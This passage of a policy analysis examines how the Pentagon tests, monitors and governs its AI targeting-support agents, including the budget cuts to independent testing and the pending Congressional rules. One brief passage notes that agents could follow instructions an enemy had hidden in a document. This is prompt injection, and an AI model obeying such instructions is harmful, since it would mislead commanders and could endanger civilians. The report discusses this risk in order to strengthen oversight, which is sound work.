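The Pentagon's AI test manual divides the work into three stages: testing the model, its integration with other systems, and its use in operations. For Agent Network, testers might first give a language model a thousand intelligence reports and count how often it drops a word such as "possible". They would then connect the agents to Maven and check that times, coordinates and access restrictions stay intact when records pass between them. Finally, they would give officers a realistic number of cases, some with planted errors, and count how many errors the officers missed.

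The results would go into an "assurance case", a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Evidence that agents can find missile launchers in open country would not support using them in a city. Courtney reports that each service sets its own standard for how much evidence is enough and does not have to accept another's conclusions. This lets a service reject another's inadequate testing, but it can also mean repeating tests that were done well.

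Courtney found that the manual's process does not require adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail, as a formal stage. The Pentagon's AI security rules are being developed separately. Agents could therefore pass tests that use ordinary reports and still follow instructions that an enemy had hidden in a document.

Testing also has to continue after the launch. If an enemy repainted its launchers or started using decoys, a vision model's accuracy would fall even though nobody had changed the software. The manual requires programme managers to detect and respond to such changes. Courtney says the monthly reports that Hegseth ordered concentrate on new capabilities, and recommends automatic monitoring and a quarterly joint test review of every Pace-Setting Project.

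In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models across the department. The team's common framework, which must cover performance standards, testing procedures and security, is due in June 2027, a year after Agent Network's launch. Until then, the project's staff can use the existing manual, but they will have to settle many of the standards themselves.

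### Who is available to do the testing?

The AI office has its own test team. At an event in April, Robert Malpass, the office's deputy chief for intelligence, praised the team's efforts to find ways to judge whether work done with AI is safe and dependable, according to Potomac Officers Club. He was speaking about the Pentagon's AI in general, but his remarks suggest that the team was still developing its methods two months before Agent Network launched.

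An internal team can test every new version and get problems fixed within days. But its managers also run the project and must show rapid progress each month, so they have a reason to play down bad results. An outside tester is slower and knows the software less well, but is freer to report that it doesn't work.

The Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, issued the AI test manual and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, arguing that some of its functions were redundant.

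The next cut would be to its money. The Pentagon's table of research and testing budgets, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), gives these figures for the account called "Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense":

| Fiscal year | Test account | All research, development and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $348.7 million | $143.3 billion |
| 2026, total | $336.1 million | $210.4 billion |
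| 2027, requested | $112.4 million | $343.7 billion |

The request would cut the account by 67 percent while the total for research, development and testing rose by 63 percent. The account's share of that total would fall from $1.60 to about 33 cents per $1,000. The cut would reduce testing that is independent of the people developing the systems. It would not eliminate two-thirds of all military testing, because the armed services pay for much of their own.

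Congress may refuse the $112.4 million request. It kept the account nearly level in fiscal 2026, after Hegseth ordered the staff cuts. Fiscal 2027 began in October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November, so the request was still pending.

The Pentagon has also cut back its work on protecting civilians. In March 2025, US news outlets reported plans to close its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress had written the center into law in 2022, which limits how much the Pentagon can change it without new legislation. Specialists in offices like these study what happened after a strike and pass on the lessons. Testers need that information because checking software's estimates of civilian harm requires knowing how many civilians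 were actually harmed.

### Keeping track of the agents

A test result applies only to the agent tested, with its particular model, instructions and data access, so testers need to know which agents exist. Potomac Officers Club, citing an unnamed Pentagon source, reports that staff on GenAI.mil built more than 100,000 agents within five weeks of getting the Agent Designer tool. At one hour per agent, reviewing them all would take 50 people about a year.

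Even the total number of agents is uncertain. In mid-May, Stanley told Congress there were more than 60,000, but he may have counted only those still in use, or only those built with certain tools.

An unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how each AI agent across the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was still enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents.

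Many of these agents do harmless jobs such as drafting reports, and reviewing each one by hand would waste time. Controlling the platform they run on would be more practical. The platform could give each agent a registered owner, limit which databases it may search, log its actions and switch it off after 90 days unless the owner renews it. An expiry date would help because staff change posts often, and an agent may keep running after the only person who understands it has left.

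Agent Network should be easier to manage, since its orchestration software can keep a list of agents and a log of what they do. MeriTalk also reports that units would get agents through a common network instead of building their own, which is encouraging. Homemade agents and the network's agents could still affect each other. For example, an analyst might use a homemade agent to summarise drone reports and save the summary in a shared database, where Agent Network's agents might later retrieve it as an ordinary record. An untested agent outside the network would then have influenced a commander's options. Labelling every summary with the software that produced it would let the network's agents, and the officers who read their options, treat it with more caution.

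### What the AI office discloses

Outsiders now have less information about who is responsible for these checks, because the AI office's website named only two senior officials by late November, down from nine in mid-September.

Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the Pentagon, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". He and others said that companies, Congress and the troops who rely on the office's software need to know who is accountable for it. A former military official warned that secrecy increases the risk that people will misuse AI.

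The Pentagon may have security reasons for withholding some names, since foreign intelligence services would be interested in the people who run Maven. That reason is less convincing here because the Pentagon itself had announced a new Maven director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, in August. The office has been changing its site in stages, so the missing information may return.

Test results matter more than the names of officials, and the office could publish the results without revealing anything useful to an enemy. It could report how many tests Agent Network has gone through, who ran them and whether the agents met the standard, while keeping target and sensor types secret.

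### What Congress can do

Congress can question officials, change the law and control funding. Its committees can also hold classified briefings, so they may know much more about Agent Network than the public does. Timing has limited public questioning. Stanley submitted his written statement to a House subcommittee in May, six weeks before the launch release, so members could not yet ask about the Pentagon's claims for the system. Senator Gallego later asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of a looser Directive 3000.09.

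New rules come mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets defence policy. In the 2026 act, Congress also required a committee to prepare policy for evaluating and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones (DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee's focus is therefore on systems beyond the agents the Pentagon is already building.

The draft for fiscal 2027 would have a more direct effect. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, two weeks before the Agent Network launch. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so it was trying to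 regulate the technology without holding it back.

| Proposed requirement | What it could mean for Agent Network |
|---|---|
| Keep records of the data and logic behind target selection | Investigators could trace how a target reached the commander |
| Let people supervise the system, intervene and stop it | Staff could halt agents that were producing bad options |
| Have the independent test office check performance against "adaptive adversaries" | An outside tester would try decoys and other tricks on the agents |
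| Collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place | A problem at one command could serve as a warning to the others |

These effects depend on whether the final law covers software that only recommends targets. It might, because Breaking Defense (2026) describes the proposed reviews as applying to "autonomous weapons and AI", a wider category than the weapon systems in Directive 3000.09. The committee also wants the independent test office to do this extra work, but the Pentagon has requested only a third of the office's previous budget. Without more money, the office would probably have to test fewer systems or do so less thoroughly.

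The most important change may be to write the directive's review process into law, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive department policy but not a statute. Hegseth could not then drop the reviews by himself either, even though Trump ordered an update of the directive five days before the committee finished its draft.

Some Democrats wanted to go further than the committee's draft, which prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

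A House subcommittee's draft included sections on reporting AI incidents, updating the policy on autonomous systems and deploying new models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Incident reporting therefore had support in both chambers at the drafting stage. The section on rapid deployment suggests that some House members share Hegseth's impatience with the current approval process.

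None of this is law yet. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July to protest the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines. Republican leaders there also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 23 July, the Senate withdrew the motion to begin debating its version (BillTrack50, 2026).

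The Senate still had only its committee's text in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act. Democrats were seeking changes to a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel as late as 12 November, according to Ioanes (2026) in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. No final text appears to be public.

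Congress will probably pass some version of the act, since this would be the 66th annual one by the Senate Armed Services Committee's count. The public fights have been about Iran, voting and Israel. Few members are attacking the AI provisions, which may help them survive, but the lack of attention also means negotiators could trade them away without much notice. If they did, the review process would remain department policy, which Hegseth can rewrite and the Barrier Removal Board can waive.
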